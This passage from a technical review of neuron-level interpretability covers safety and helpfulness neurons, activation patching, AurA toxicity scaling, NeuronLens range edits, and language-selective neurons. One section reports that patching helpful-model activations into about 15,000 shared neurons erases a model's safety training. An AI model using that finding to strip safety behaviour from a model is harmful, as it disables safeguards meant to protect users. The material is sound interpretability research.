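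## Safety and helpfulness: one set of neurons, two activation patterns

The personality methods assign each neuron to one pole of a trait, so they can't show what happens when two attributes rely on the same neuron. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They trained one copy of a model to give safe replies and another to give helpful ones, and found that training had changed largely the same neurons in both. When they copied those neurons' activations from one model into the other, the receiving model took on much of the source model's behaviour.

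The "alignment tax" is the common finding that training a model to be safer makes it less helpful. It may occur because the two goals need different activations from the same neurons. The experiments support this explanation fairly well for the models tested, but they don't establish whether the test measured safety and helpfulness as two attributes or only a single choice between answering and refusing.

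### Scoring neurons by how much training changes them

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary chat conversations. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. For safety training, the pairs came from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset of human preferences.

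They find safety neurons by comparing the chat model with the safety-trained one:

1. Let the chat model answer 200 prompts, with up to 256 tokens per answer.
2. Run both models on these same texts and record each feed-forward neuron's activation at every generated token.
3. For each neuron, square the difference between the two models' activations, average over all tokens and take the square root. This is the neuron's change score.
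4. Rank the neurons by change score and keep the top 20,000.

A neuron whose activation differs by 0.1 at half the tokens and by zero at the rest scores about 0.07, well above the cutoff of around 0.035 for the top 20,000. Those 20,000 neurons are 5.7% of all feed-forward neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

### Patching at every token

Activation patching replaces chosen activations in one model with those from another run or another model. Researchers usually do this for a single predicted token, but whether a reply is safe depends on the whole reply. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the patch at each token, a method they call dynamic activation patching. They run the safety-trained model on the text so far and store the activations of its safety neurons. They then run the chat model on the same text, replacing the activations of those neurons with the stored values,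 and it predicts the next token. They add that token to the text and repeat these steps for the next one.

This method preserves how a neuron's activation varies from token to token, whereas replacing it with a fixed average removes that variation. But the method requires a model that already has the desired behaviour, so it is more useful for testing an explanation than for steering.

A separate model gives each reply a cost score, which is lower for safer replies. On BeaverTails, a set of risky questions, patching lowered the Llama chat model's cost from −2.4 to −12.0, about the same as the safety-trained model's −11.8. Chen and colleagues say that patching recovers over 90% of the gain from safety training. This holds for Llama and Mistral on BeaverTails, but patching recovered only 81% for Gemma, and 67% to 104% on three other sets of risky prompts. The patch barely affected how well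 the chat models predicted Wikipedia text.

Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect on safety. This control is weaker than it looks because most neurons have nearly the same activation in both models, so copying a random set hardly changes anything. The result shows that a small share of neurons accounts for most of the effect of training, but not that those neurons specialise in safety. Some of the top safety neurons in Llama promote food-related words, conjunctions or closing brackets.

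The selection of safety neurons is at least stable. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, and the resulting sets overlapped by more than 95%.

### Giving the shared neurons the other model's values

Chen and colleagues trained another copy of each model on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and used the same method to find the neurons that changed most. About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety and helpfulness lists, or 75% of each list if both had 20,000. They then patched only these shared neurons, in both directions. Each cell below gives the change in cost, then the change in a helpfulness score, where higher is better.

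| Model | Helpful activations in the safe model | Safe activations in the helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +9.7 / +9.3 | −12.9 / −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.4 / +7.3 | −11.9 / −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | +2.8 / +2.1 | −8.3 / −2.9 |

In all three models, the helpful activations made the safe model more helpful and less safe, and the safe activations had the opposite effect on the helpful model. Safety training had lowered Llama's cost score by 9.4 on the same benchmark, and the helpful activations raised it by 9.7, which more than erased the safety gain. In Gemma, they reversed only about half of the gain.

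This is much stronger evidence than an overlap figure, because changing only the values of the same set of neurons changes the model's behaviour. A rule that excludes every shared neuron, as Lai and colleagues' method does for styles, would keep only 5,000 of the 20,000 safety neurons and probably discard much of the mechanism.

Chen and colleagues didn't patch those 5,000 neurons separately, so the test can't show that the shared ones matter more. The size of the trade-off also depends on the direction. In Llama, the helpful activations raised helpfulness by 9.3, but the safe ones lowered it by only 3.5. If the shared neurons fully controlled helpfulness, the two changes would be about equal. The shared neurons' effect therefore probably depends on the values of the other neurons, which differ between the two models.

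Chen and colleagues revised the paper for the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. The new figures show the same pattern, according to Papernotes' summary of the revised version, which gives the size of each change but not its direction. For Llama, the helpful activations changed cost by 7.3 and helpfulness by 8.0, while the safe activations changed cost by 10.1 and helpfulness by 2.3. For Mistral, the helpful activations changed cost by 6.6 and helpfulness by 8.1, and the safe activations changed them by 10.7 and 1.0.

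### Chance, a common dataset and the training method

Two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 7B would share about 1,100, far fewer than the 15,000 that safety and helpfulness share. The real chance level is somewhat higher because the safety neurons in Llama lie mostly in the deeper layers. But chance would produce an overlap of 15,000 only if both lists fit into the same two or three layers, and they spread over many. The 75% overlap is also lower than the 95% overlap between training seeds, which suggests a real difference between the two objectives.

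A common source could explain some of the overlap. Both halves of HH-RLHF contain open-ended conversations with similar assistants, so a model trained on either half might learn some of the same things about dialogue. Chen and colleagues also ranked neurons by change score for seven preference datasets: two each for safety, helpfulness and reasoning, and one for extracting information from text. The safety and helpfulness rankings correlated strongly with each other and much less with the rest. One safety dataset and one helpfulness dataset come from outside HH-RLHF, so its conversations can't fully explain the similarity. However, the 15,000 shared neurons and the patching test come only from HH-RLHF.

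The low correlations with other skills are harder to interpret. In Gemma, one of the safety datasets didn't fit the pattern, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its small size (740 examples). But one of the reasoning datasets has only 984 examples, so too little training could equally explain its low correlations. That explanation is less likely for the other reasoning dataset, which has 18,726 examples from Stack Exchange. The type of text may explain its low correlations better, because technical answers activate different neurons from everyday conversation.

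The training method also makes overlap more likely. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which freezes the model's weights and learns multipliers for its activations. They applied it only to the feed-forward neurons, so training learned one multiplier per neuron, 352,256 in Llama. The attention weights and each neuron's input and output weights stayed the same. Copying every feed-forward activation from one trained model to another would therefore reproduce the first model's outputs exactly. Copying only some of them can be expected to transfer behaviour, so the main finding is how few are enough.

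For a given input to a neuron, the change in its activation is the change in its multiplier times its original activation. If one neuron usually has an activation of 2 and its multiplier changes by 0.05, and another has an activation of 0.2 and a multiplier change of 0.4, their change scores are about 0.10 and 0.08. The first ranks higher although training altered its multiplier far less. Neurons that are strongly active in all conversation therefore tend to make both lists. This makes the overlap less informative but doesn't undermine the patching test, which depends on the activation values themselves.

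Squaring the differences also removes their sign. If safety training raises a neuron's multiplier from 1.0 to 1.2, helpfulness training might lower it to 0.8 or also raise it to 1.2. The change score would be the same in both cases, but the objectives conflict only in the first. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 15,000 neurons have multipliers that the two objectives change in opposite directions. Correlating the two sets of multiplier changes would be an easy way to check, because each model has only one multiplier per neuron. If many multipliers change in the same direction, the trade-off might depend on far fewer than 15,000 neurons.

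### Two attributes, or one choice between answering and refusing?

Chen and colleagues measured both safety and helpfulness on BeaverTails. On a risky question, a full answer is usually more helpful and less safe than a refusal. A neuron that makes the model more willing to answer would therefore change both scores, even if it had no effect on the quality of replies to ordinary questions. In that case, safety and helpfulness would be closer to contrasting attributes, like formal and informal, than to two separate attributes that share neurons. Measuring helpfulness on ordinary questions would help distinguish these possibilities.

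In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested many more kinds of question. They studied reward models, which score replies instead of writing them and provide the feedback in some kinds of preference training. They trained three reward models from each of six small language models (at most 1.7 billion parameters), one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for both. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they trained all the weights. They also used HH-RLHF, so the question about that dataset's influence remains.

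The harmless and helpful models differed sharply on refusals. When refusing was right, the harmless model preferred the correct reply 97% of the time and the helpful model 8%. When answering was right, the figures were 12% and 92%, respectively. They also differed on an easy set of ordinary instructions, where the helpful model preferred the better reply 87% of the time and the harmless model only 18%, far worse than guessing. The harmless model had apparently learned something broader than when to refuse, perhaps a preference for short or evasive replies.

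Tanwar and Atanasova selected the neurons with the highest average activations in each specialist, about 10% of the total. The two lists had a Jaccard overlap of about 50%, so they shared about two-thirds of their neurons. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Random lists drawn without matching layers would overlap by only about 5%, so ignoring layers can make an overlap look much more surprising than it is. Even the 30% baseline doesn't account for neurons that are highly active on almost any text.

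They then zeroed groups of neurons in the model trained for both goals:

| Neurons zeroed | Harmlessness accuracy, points | Helpfulness accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmless-only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpful-only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The earlier study lacked this comparison. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a 50% overlap makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the others, and its neurons may also be more active. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that editing only the unshared neurons would have little effect in these models.

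Zeroing can't show whether the two goals require different activations in the shared neurons, so Tanwar and Atanasova also patched activations from each specialist into the combined model. They scored a task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones. If every patch had some effect, −0.50 would mean that the two patches moved accuracy in opposite directions three times as often as in the same direction. This result supports Chen and colleagues' main claim using a different training method. But on helpfulness tasks the average was close to zero (−0.04, against +0.09 for random neurons), so the evidence for conflict comes almost entirely from harmlessness tasks.

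How much the conflict lowers accuracy may also depend on the model's size. In the SmolLM2 family, the combined model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs was about 6 points below the average of the two specialists at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models don't show this trend. If the SmolLM2 trend is real, larger models may be able to satisfy both goals despite sharing neurons, for example by using different combinations of activation values in different contexts.

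### Other methods find other safety neurons

The neurons found with different training seeds overlap heavily, but other methods might not find the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, compared four ways of locating safety-related parts of a model, from single weights to whole layers. Using ten datasets, they found only low to moderate overlap between the parts identified. Chen and colleagues varied the seed but kept the dataset and selection rule the same, which is a much easier test of stability.

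Where safety neurons are found also depends on where researchers look. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found them mostly in attention (*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*), which the training used by Chen and colleagues could not change. According to Papernotes, the revised version of Chen and colleagues' paper tested Zhao and colleagues' selection method and found that the neurons it selected recovered little of the safety gain. But the models in that test differed only in their feed-forward multipliers, which favours methods that look for neurons in the feed-forward layers.

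So few neurons probably don't carry most of the effect in general, either. Yang, Sondej and colleagues analysed four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from shifts spread over all the feed-forward neurons. This doesn't directly contradict Chen and colleagues, who chose neurons by how much training changed them, not by their link to toxic text. But it shows that training can control an attribute mostly through neurons other than those most clearly associated with it.

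Excluding shared neurons doesn't always remove the safety mechanism. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) defines neurons as rows or columns of the attention weight matrices and removes from its safety set any that ordinary prompts also activate. The remaining neurons still had a large effect on safety, while random neurons had very little. This filter removes neurons that safety shares with general language processing, and those may be less necessary for safety than the neurons it shares with helpfulness.

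Different sets of neurons may be able to produce the same behaviour. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), two selection methods agreed on only a small fraction of their top neurons, yet edits based on either made models refuse harmful requests. The 15,000 neurons shared by safety and helpfulness may therefore be one of several sets that training could use to adjust safety, and another set might overlap less with helpfulness.

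## Editing part of a neuron's activity: graded scaling and activation ranges

If two attributes require different values from the same neuron, switching it off is crude, and leaving it out of the edit gives up the control it offers. Two methods fall between these options. AurA scales each neuron down by an amount that depends on how well it detects the unwanted attribute. NeuronLens changes a neuron only when its value is in the range typical of the target attribute. Both usually do less damage than zeroing whole neurons, but there is little evidence that either can separate two opposite attributes.

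### AurA: scaling each neuron by how well it detects toxicity

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treat every neuron as a possible detector of toxic language. A neuron here is one output of any linear layer outside attention, before the activation function. In a gated layer, this makes the gate reading gᵢ · x and the input reading uᵢ · x two separate neurons. The method has three steps:

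1. Run the model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments, and record the neuron's highest value in each comment.
2. Compute the neuron's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment produces a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.
3. If the AUROC is above 0.5, multiply the neuron's value by 2(1 − AUROC) at every token. Leave all other neurons alone.

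Suppose two toxic comments produce values of 5 and 3, and three non-toxic ones produce 4, 2 and 1. The toxic value is higher in five of the six pairs of toxic and non-toxic comments, so the AUROC is 0.83 and the multiplier is 0.33. An AUROC of 0.6 gives a multiplier of 0.8, and 0.95 gives 0.1. The formula needs no tuning. One can also build the multipliers into the weights, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

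About half of the neurons unrelated to toxicity will score slightly above 0.5 by chance, so AurA edits them too. With 2,500 comments, chance usually moves the score by only about 0.014, which gives a multiplier of 0.97. This grading is essential. In MPT-7B, zeroing every neuron that scored above 0.5, or scaling them all down by one fixed factor, pushed perplexity above 1,000, while AurA raised it by 0.34 editing the same neurons.

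Suau and colleagues compared AurA with zeroing only the best detectors. For each model, they zeroed the number of neurons that reduced toxicity the most while raising perplexity by less than 2. Each cell below lists, in order, a classifier's toxicity score for the model's continuations of risky prompts, perplexity on Wikipedia, and average accuracy on five tests of common sense and factual knowledge.

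| Model | Unedited | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 / 9.00 / 50.4% | 0.346 / 8.99 / 50.7% | 0.180 / 9.52 / 48.0% |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 / 7.39 / 57.1% | 0.389 / 7.38 / 56.8% | 0.243 / 7.63 / 56.9% |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 / 5.98 / 47.9% | 0.290 / 6.04 / 48.2% | 0.187 / 6.32 / 46.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 / 5.98 / 53.1% | 0.131 / 7.92 / 48.9% | 0.218 / 7.96 / 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.380 / 6.24 / 57.2% | 0.103 / 6.78 / 56.9% | 0.173 / 6.96 / 57.2% |

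In the Falcon and MPT models, AurA cut toxicity by a third to a half, while zeroing barely reduced it. Llama 2 and Mistral are the only models in the table with gated layers, and there zeroing reduced toxicity more than AurA did. Zeroing lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 4.2 points. In Mistral, it barely affected accuracy and gave slightly lower perplexity than AurA, so zeroing was the better edit overall.

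Suau and colleagues note the difference in architecture but don't test whether it is the cause. AurA may scale gated neurons twice. If both readings of a gated neuron have a multiplier of 0.5 and the gate reading is 4, the neuron's activation falls to about 22% of its original value instead of 50%. Double scaling fits the perplexity figures, which rose by 33% in Llama 2 and 12% in Mistral but by no more than 6% in the other three models.

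Another alternative to zeroing is to scale all the chosen detectors by the same factor. In MPT-7B, halving the activations of a well-chosen number of detectors reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. AurA reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.8, and its main advantage is that it requires no search for the right settings.

The toxicity experiments also include a control that the formality experiments lack. Over five runs, turning down random neurons in MPT-7B raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged. The detectors therefore influence toxicity, and turning them down doesn't reduce it merely by disrupting the model.

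### What else the toxicity edit changes

AurA doesn't account for whether a toxicity neuron also responds to something else. If a neuron has an AUROC of 0.9 for toxicity and 0.9 for informality, AurA multiplies its activation by 0.2 in every sentence, including friendly informal ones. Such neurons may be common, since toxic comments are probably less formal than other Wikipedia comments. Suau and colleagues didn't measure the formality or politeness of the edited models' text.

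They did find that the edited models gave longer answers, an unintended change in style that lowered TriviaQA scores. AurA halved toxicity on average when instructions encouraged Falcon-7B-instruct to give toxic replies, but it failed against some instructions to be unethical and foolish, attributes that seem much closer to toxicity than verbosity does. Suau and colleagues suspect that the Wikipedia comments don't capture those two attributes.

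AurA raised the models' perplexity on toxic comments by a median of 193 points. Making abusive text less probable is desirable when a model is generating text, but it may also have the side effect of making the model worse at summarising or classifying such text.

In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied the same scaling formula to 7- and 13-billion-parameter models that take both images and text. They measured each neuron's AUROC on toxic and non-toxic answers about images, and scaled only neurons above an adjustable threshold. The average share of harmful replies fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. The test questions came from a benchmark that had also supplied images for finding the neurons, but the examples were different. Like the original study, *SGM* is about suppressing a single attribute.

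### Related concepts share detectors

Neurons that detect one concept often detect similar ones too. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) studied everyday concepts such as "dog" in EleutherAI's Pythia models. For each concept, they scored neurons on 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other concepts. They used average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, as the score and counted any neuron above 0.5 as a detector. A neuron that couldn't distinguish the concept would score about 0.29, the share of sentences about it.

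They then compared the overlap between two concepts' detectors with how similar people judged the concepts to be. Across 1,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.70 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.79 in the largest (12 billion). The correlation between different people's judgements was 0.84. The final version of the paper, *ExpertLens* (2026), reports that detector neurons also match human judgements better than features from sparse autoencoders.

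These overlaps are more trustworthy than most because the detector lists are stable. In a pilot study on GPT-2, lists made from different samples of sentences about the same concept had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.8. Concepts in the same category also share more neurons. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 42% of the neurons that detected all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" also detected "animal". When Fedzechkina and colleagues paired "animal" with concepts from a randomly chosen category, such as clothes, the figure was 8%.

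If styles behave like these concepts, turning down the detectors of one style will also turn down many detectors of similar styles. But styles may behave differently, because "dog" and "cat" are topics, and sentences about them share many words. The researchers also didn't edit any neurons, so the overlaps don't show how much changing one concept would affect another.

### NeuronLens: editing a neuron only within a range

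AurA turns a neuron down whenever it is active. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue that a neuron can take different values for different concepts, so an edit can apply only at certain values. They use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's hidden state, usually the penultimate layer's, rather than a feed-forward unit.

They first show that concepts share neurons. For each concept, they rank the coordinates by average absolute value and take the top 30%. In GPT-2, the lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected for random lists. Some of the excess may come from coordinates that have large values on any text.

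To remove a concept, NeuronLens does the following for each neuron on the concept's list:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's values on examples of the concept.
2. Define the concept's range as μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ. If the values follow a normal distribution, this contains almost 99% of them.
3. When the model runs, set the neuron to zero if its value lies within the range. Otherwise leave it unchanged.

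The rule assumes that each concept's values form a single cluster. Haider and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with five datasets. Averaged over neurons, skewness was close to 0 and kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. The skewness figure is weak evidence, because neurons skewed in opposite directions cancel out in the average. When each neuron was tested separately, over 90% of neurons stayed within 10 percentage points of the normal cumulative distribution.

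This second test is lenient enough to pass a neuron whose values for one concept form two clusters of equal size and spread, with means four within-cluster standard deviations apart. Those values would deviate from the normal distribution by about 9.9 points, just within the limit. But their kurtosis would be about 1.7, so the averages suggest that such neurons are uncommon. A single rough bell curve probably describes most neurons in this layer fairly well.

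### How far apart two concepts need to be

The distance between the curves matters more than their shape. Suppose a neuron's values average 5 for sports news and 7 for business news, each with a standard deviation of 1. The range for sports, 2.5 to 7.5, also contains about 69% of the business values, so an edit meant to remove sports would zero the neuron for most business articles. If business news averaged 9, only 7% of its values would fall inside the range.

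The table repeats the calculation for other distances, and adds how well the neuron would distinguish the two concepts by AUROC.

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | AUROC | Second concept's values inside the first one's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 7% |

A neuron can therefore be an excellent detector and still be hard to edit this way. The first row shows the cutoff DPN-LE uses for personality neurons. At that distance, restricting the edit to a range would spare almost nothing.

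A narrower range leaves more of the second concept's activations unchanged, but also more of the first's. In the original example, a range of one standard deviation on each side would include only 16% of the business values, but just 68% of the sports values. Haider and colleagues tried different widths on GPT-2 with AG-News, a dataset of news articles in four categories. Widening the range from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations lowered accuracy on the target category from 90% to 61%, while accuracy on the others fell only from 94.5% to 93.1%. Widening it to 4.5 lowered target accuracy by less than 2 more points, but lowered accuracy on the others by more than 5. A width of 2.5 is therefore a sensible choice for that model.

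The edit also changes abruptly at the edges of the range. In the sports example, a value of 7.4 becomes 0 while a value of 7.6 is unchanged, so two nearly identical sentences could receive very different edits.

In practice, many of the distributions are close together. Haider and colleagues report the overlap between each pair of concepts in an appendix, using a measure based on AUROC, though they describe the overlap as limited. In Llama, it exceeded 50% in 48% of cases for DBPedia (encyclopedia articles in 14 categories), 56% for AG-News and 76% for Emotions (short texts labelled with one of six emotions).

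### Whole neurons against ranges

In the main experiments, the model assigned each text to a category, and the edit was meant to make it fail on one target category but not on the others. BERT and GPT-2 were fine-tuned, while Llama 3.2 3B was given a few examples in the prompt. The edits covered 50% of the coordinates in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. Each cell gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first on the target category and then on the others.

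| Model and dataset | Zeroing whole neurons | Zeroing within the range |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 / +1.2 | −26.1 / +1.3 |
| BERT, Emotions | −29.1 / +1.3 | −27.9 / +1.4 |
| BERT, DBPedia | −2.8 / 0.0 | −1.5 / 0.0 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 / −15.5 | −84.9 / −6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | −73.5 / −10.3 | −73.7 / −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 / −15.4 | −78.2 / −1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 / −66.0 | −93.5 / −48.4 |
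| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 / −69.6 | −79.7 / −59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 / −91.2 | −98.6 / −66.3 |

The two edits affect the target about equally. This follows almost directly from the rule, because nearly all of the target's values lie inside its range, which makes the two edits nearly the same for target texts. The figures for the other categories are more informative.

Range edits removed more than half of the collateral loss in GPT-2, but much of the damage remained in Llama. Llama began with 100% accuracy on AG-News and DBPedia because Haider and colleagues used only examples it had classified correctly. The range edit removed its ability to recognize the target category, but also reduced its accuracy on the other categories to 52% on AG-News and 34% on DBPedia.

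How much ranges help also depends on how many neurons one edits. When Haider and colleagues edited 20% of GPT-2's coordinates on Emotions instead of 50%, accuracy on the other emotions fell by 6.0 points with whole-neuron zeroing and 4.5 with ranges, while accuracy on the target fell by 57 points with both. The smaller edit thus gave the other emotions some of the protection that ranges give, but had a weaker effect on the target.

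Editing only activation ranges preserved general abilities better than zeroing whole neurons. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to about 8 with range edits, and to between 11.6 and 12.8 with whole neurons zeroed. MMLU accuracy was 53% before any edit, between 51% and 53% with whole neurons zeroed, and essentially unchanged with range edits.

These figures may overstate how useful the method is for steering. Haider and colleagues measured the ranges at the point where Llama is about to name a category. Activations may differ in ordinary prose, in which case the edit would seldom act on Wikipedia text. It would then do little harm, but it would also do little to change the style of a normal reply.

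### Milder changes within the range

Haider and colleagues also tried replacing a neuron's value with its average on Wikipedia text, and multiplying it by a fixed factor. (The paper gives this factor as both 0.5 and 0.125.) A fourth version, adaptive damping, multiplies a value x by

0.5 × |x − μ| / 2.5σ

so the multiplier is 0 at the concept's mean and rises to 0.5 at the edges of the range. This makes the jump at the edge smaller but doesn't remove it.

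The table shows results for Llama on DBPedia. Each cell gives the change in accuracy on the target category, then on the other categories, then the change in perplexity. The accuracy figures are simple averages over the 14 categories, so they differ slightly from the trimmed averages above.

| Change to the neuron | Whole neuron | Within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −98 / −90 / +5.2 | −98 / −66 / +0.9 |
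| Replace with average | −94 / −63 / +7.9 | −94 / −41 / +0.5 |
| Multiply by a fixed factor | −71 / −32 / +3.2 | −70 / −23 / +0.7 |
| Adaptive damping | not tested | −69 / −19 / +0.5 |

Restricting edits to activation ranges kept perplexity low for every type of edit. For the other categories, the type of edit mattered at least as much as the use of ranges. Replacing whole neurons with their averages hurt the other categories slightly less than zeroing neurons within ranges, and multiplying whole neurons by a factor hurt them about half as much. The comparison with scaling is not quite fair, because scaling also left more of the target intact. Within ranges, replacing values with their average is a clearer improvement over zeroing them, because the drop on the target was almost the same while the drop on the other categories fell from 66 points to 41.

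### Ranges work only near the output

In GPT-2, Haider and colleagues found that the categories' activation ranges overlap heavily in the early layers, begin to separate around layers 5 and 6, and become more distinct in later layers.

They then tried the range edit in each of GPT-2's 12 layers, using the Emotions dataset and 20% of the coordinates. In layer 12, it lowered target accuracy by 57 points and accuracy on the other emotions by 4.5. In layer 5, it lowered target accuracy by 50 points and accuracy on the other emotions by 57. In layer 10, it lowered accuracy on the other emotions by 23 points, compared with 14 for zeroing whole neurons, although it also lowered target accuracy more. Restricting an edit to a range therefore doesn't necessarily reduce collateral damage, perhaps because zeroing some coordinates and not others produces combinations that never normally occur in the model.

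The method works best in the last layer, which raises a doubt about what it removes. Just before the model outputs "Sports", the hidden state must make that word more likely than "Business". A coordinate with distinct values for the two categories may therefore represent the label the model is about to write, and zeroing it may stop the model from writing the label without affecting how it processes or generates text about sport. NAM-TST also edits the last layer and has the same weakness.

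Haider and colleagues give example texts as evidence that different values of a neuron have different meanings. For one coordinate associated with science and technology, articles near the mean were about computer chips, while articles at the upper edge were more about business, such as one on subscription plans for wireless internet. But the language model that described these examples was given the dataset's categories and which end of the range each text came from, which could have biased it toward finding business themes in technology articles.

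### Combining ranges with steering vectors and learned features

Two experiments in the appendices compare activation ranges with steering vectors on AG-News in Llama 3.2 3B. The steering vector is the average hidden state for the target category minus the average for the other categories, and the edit subtracts twice this vector in layer 14.

In the first experiment, ordinary steering almost completely removed three of the four categories, lowering accuracy on each by at least 98 points, but it lowered accuracy on world news by only 3. It was far more precise than the range edit on two categories. Removing sports lowered accuracy on the other categories by 1 point with steering and 34 with the range edit, and removing science and technology lowered it by 3 and 39. However, the range edit worked on all four categories and raised perplexity by about half as much as steering did.

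The second experiment combined the methods by applying the steering vector only to coordinates within the target's range. The researchers also computed the vector from the last token instead of an average over tokens, so the results aren't directly comparable with the first experiment's. On average, adding ranges cut the rise in perplexity from 4.1 to 1.3. It didn't protect the other categories, which lost 24 points with ordinary steering and 26 with ranges.

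Haider and colleagues also applied ranges to features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B, again on DBPedia. For each category, they zeroed 81 features of a 16,000-feature autoencoder or 59 of a 65,000-feature one. Compared with zeroing whole features, using ranges reduced the loss on other categories from 16.9 to 14.0 points with the smaller autoencoder and from 17.5 to 9.8 with the larger one. Ranges reduced the rise in perplexity by a much larger proportion, from 9.5 to 1.0 points with the smaller autoencoder and from 6.2 to 0.3 with the larger one.

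The features gave only limited control over the target. With the larger autoencoder, zeroing whole features lowered the model's probability for the correct target category by 24 points and for the other categories by 22. Editing only activation ranges reduced the drop for the other categories to 13 points, which is still more than half of the original unwanted effect.

### Opposite attributes are the hard case

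The test closest to formal and informal text is the one on positive and negative reviews. In these two-class tasks, accuracy on the target fell by 4 to 94 points, depending on the model and dataset. Haider and colleagues call the effect of both edits on the target moderate, though the results vary too much for that description. They suggest that models store such broad concepts more redundantly.

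For Llama, the results on two datasets of film reviews were:

| Dataset and target | Zeroing whole neurons, target / opposite | Zeroing within the range, target / opposite |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, negative | −64.3 / −51.5 | −64.0 / −50.2 |
| IMDB, positive | −87.7 / −27.3 | −87.3 / −26.5 |
| SST2, negative | −53.2 / −42.0 | −53.2 / −40.4 |
| SST2, positive | −28.9 / −32.6 | −28.4 / −30.6 |

Limiting the edit to an activation range reduced the drop for the opposite label by only 1 to 2 points, probably because most activation values for positive reviews fall inside the range for negative ones, and vice versa. It reduced the drop for Llama by 10 to 25 points on the datasets with more categories, where some pairs, such as companies and plants, have little in common.

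In GPT-2, neither edit reduced accuracy on the opposite label, and accuracy usually rose by a few points. This isn't evidence of clean separation, because a model that stops answering "negative" will answer "positive" more often and so get more positive reviews right. Testing whether the edit left positive sentiment intact would require a measure other than the choice between two labels.

Ranges worked better when Llama had to predict a particular word. In tests on pronouns such as "he", "she" and "they", both edits lowered accuracy on the target by an average of 73 points, but accuracy on other pronouns fell by only 6 points with ranges, compared with 24 with the other edit. Haider and colleagues had selected these neurons by the difference between their average values instead of by size, which probably helped because it favours neurons whose ranges are far apart. They found similar benefits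 for punctuation marks, opening brackets and verb forms, though with only 100 test examples per concept.

The same selection rule would be worth trying on formality or politeness. But a style affects many words in a reply, while a pronoun is a single prediction, so the ranges would have to stay distinct across the whole reply, including the words that formal and informal text share. The classification and pronoun tests don't show whether they do.

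## Output language: selective neurons and their limits

Output language is a useful comparison for style because a classifier can check it easily and most languages have their own words and often their own script. It should therefore be one of the easiest attributes to control separately with neuron interventions. These interventions are fairly effective at controlling which language a model writes in, but much less so when two languages are similar, and there is little evidence that they improve what the model can do in a language.

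### Zeroing one language's neurons

Tang and colleagues devised LAPE to find language neurons. It is the same entropy rule that produced the 95% overlap for political style. In LLaMA-2 70B, they zeroed the neurons LAPE selected for one language at a time, and GPT-4 rated the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for four of the languages.

| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
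|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were zeroed, and zeroing random neurons had little effect. But zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score almost as much as zeroing the French ones. This cross-language effect was weaker for Chinese and Japanese, which share about 25% of their neurons. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the Japanese score by 0.55 points, about half as much as zeroing the Japanese neurons did.

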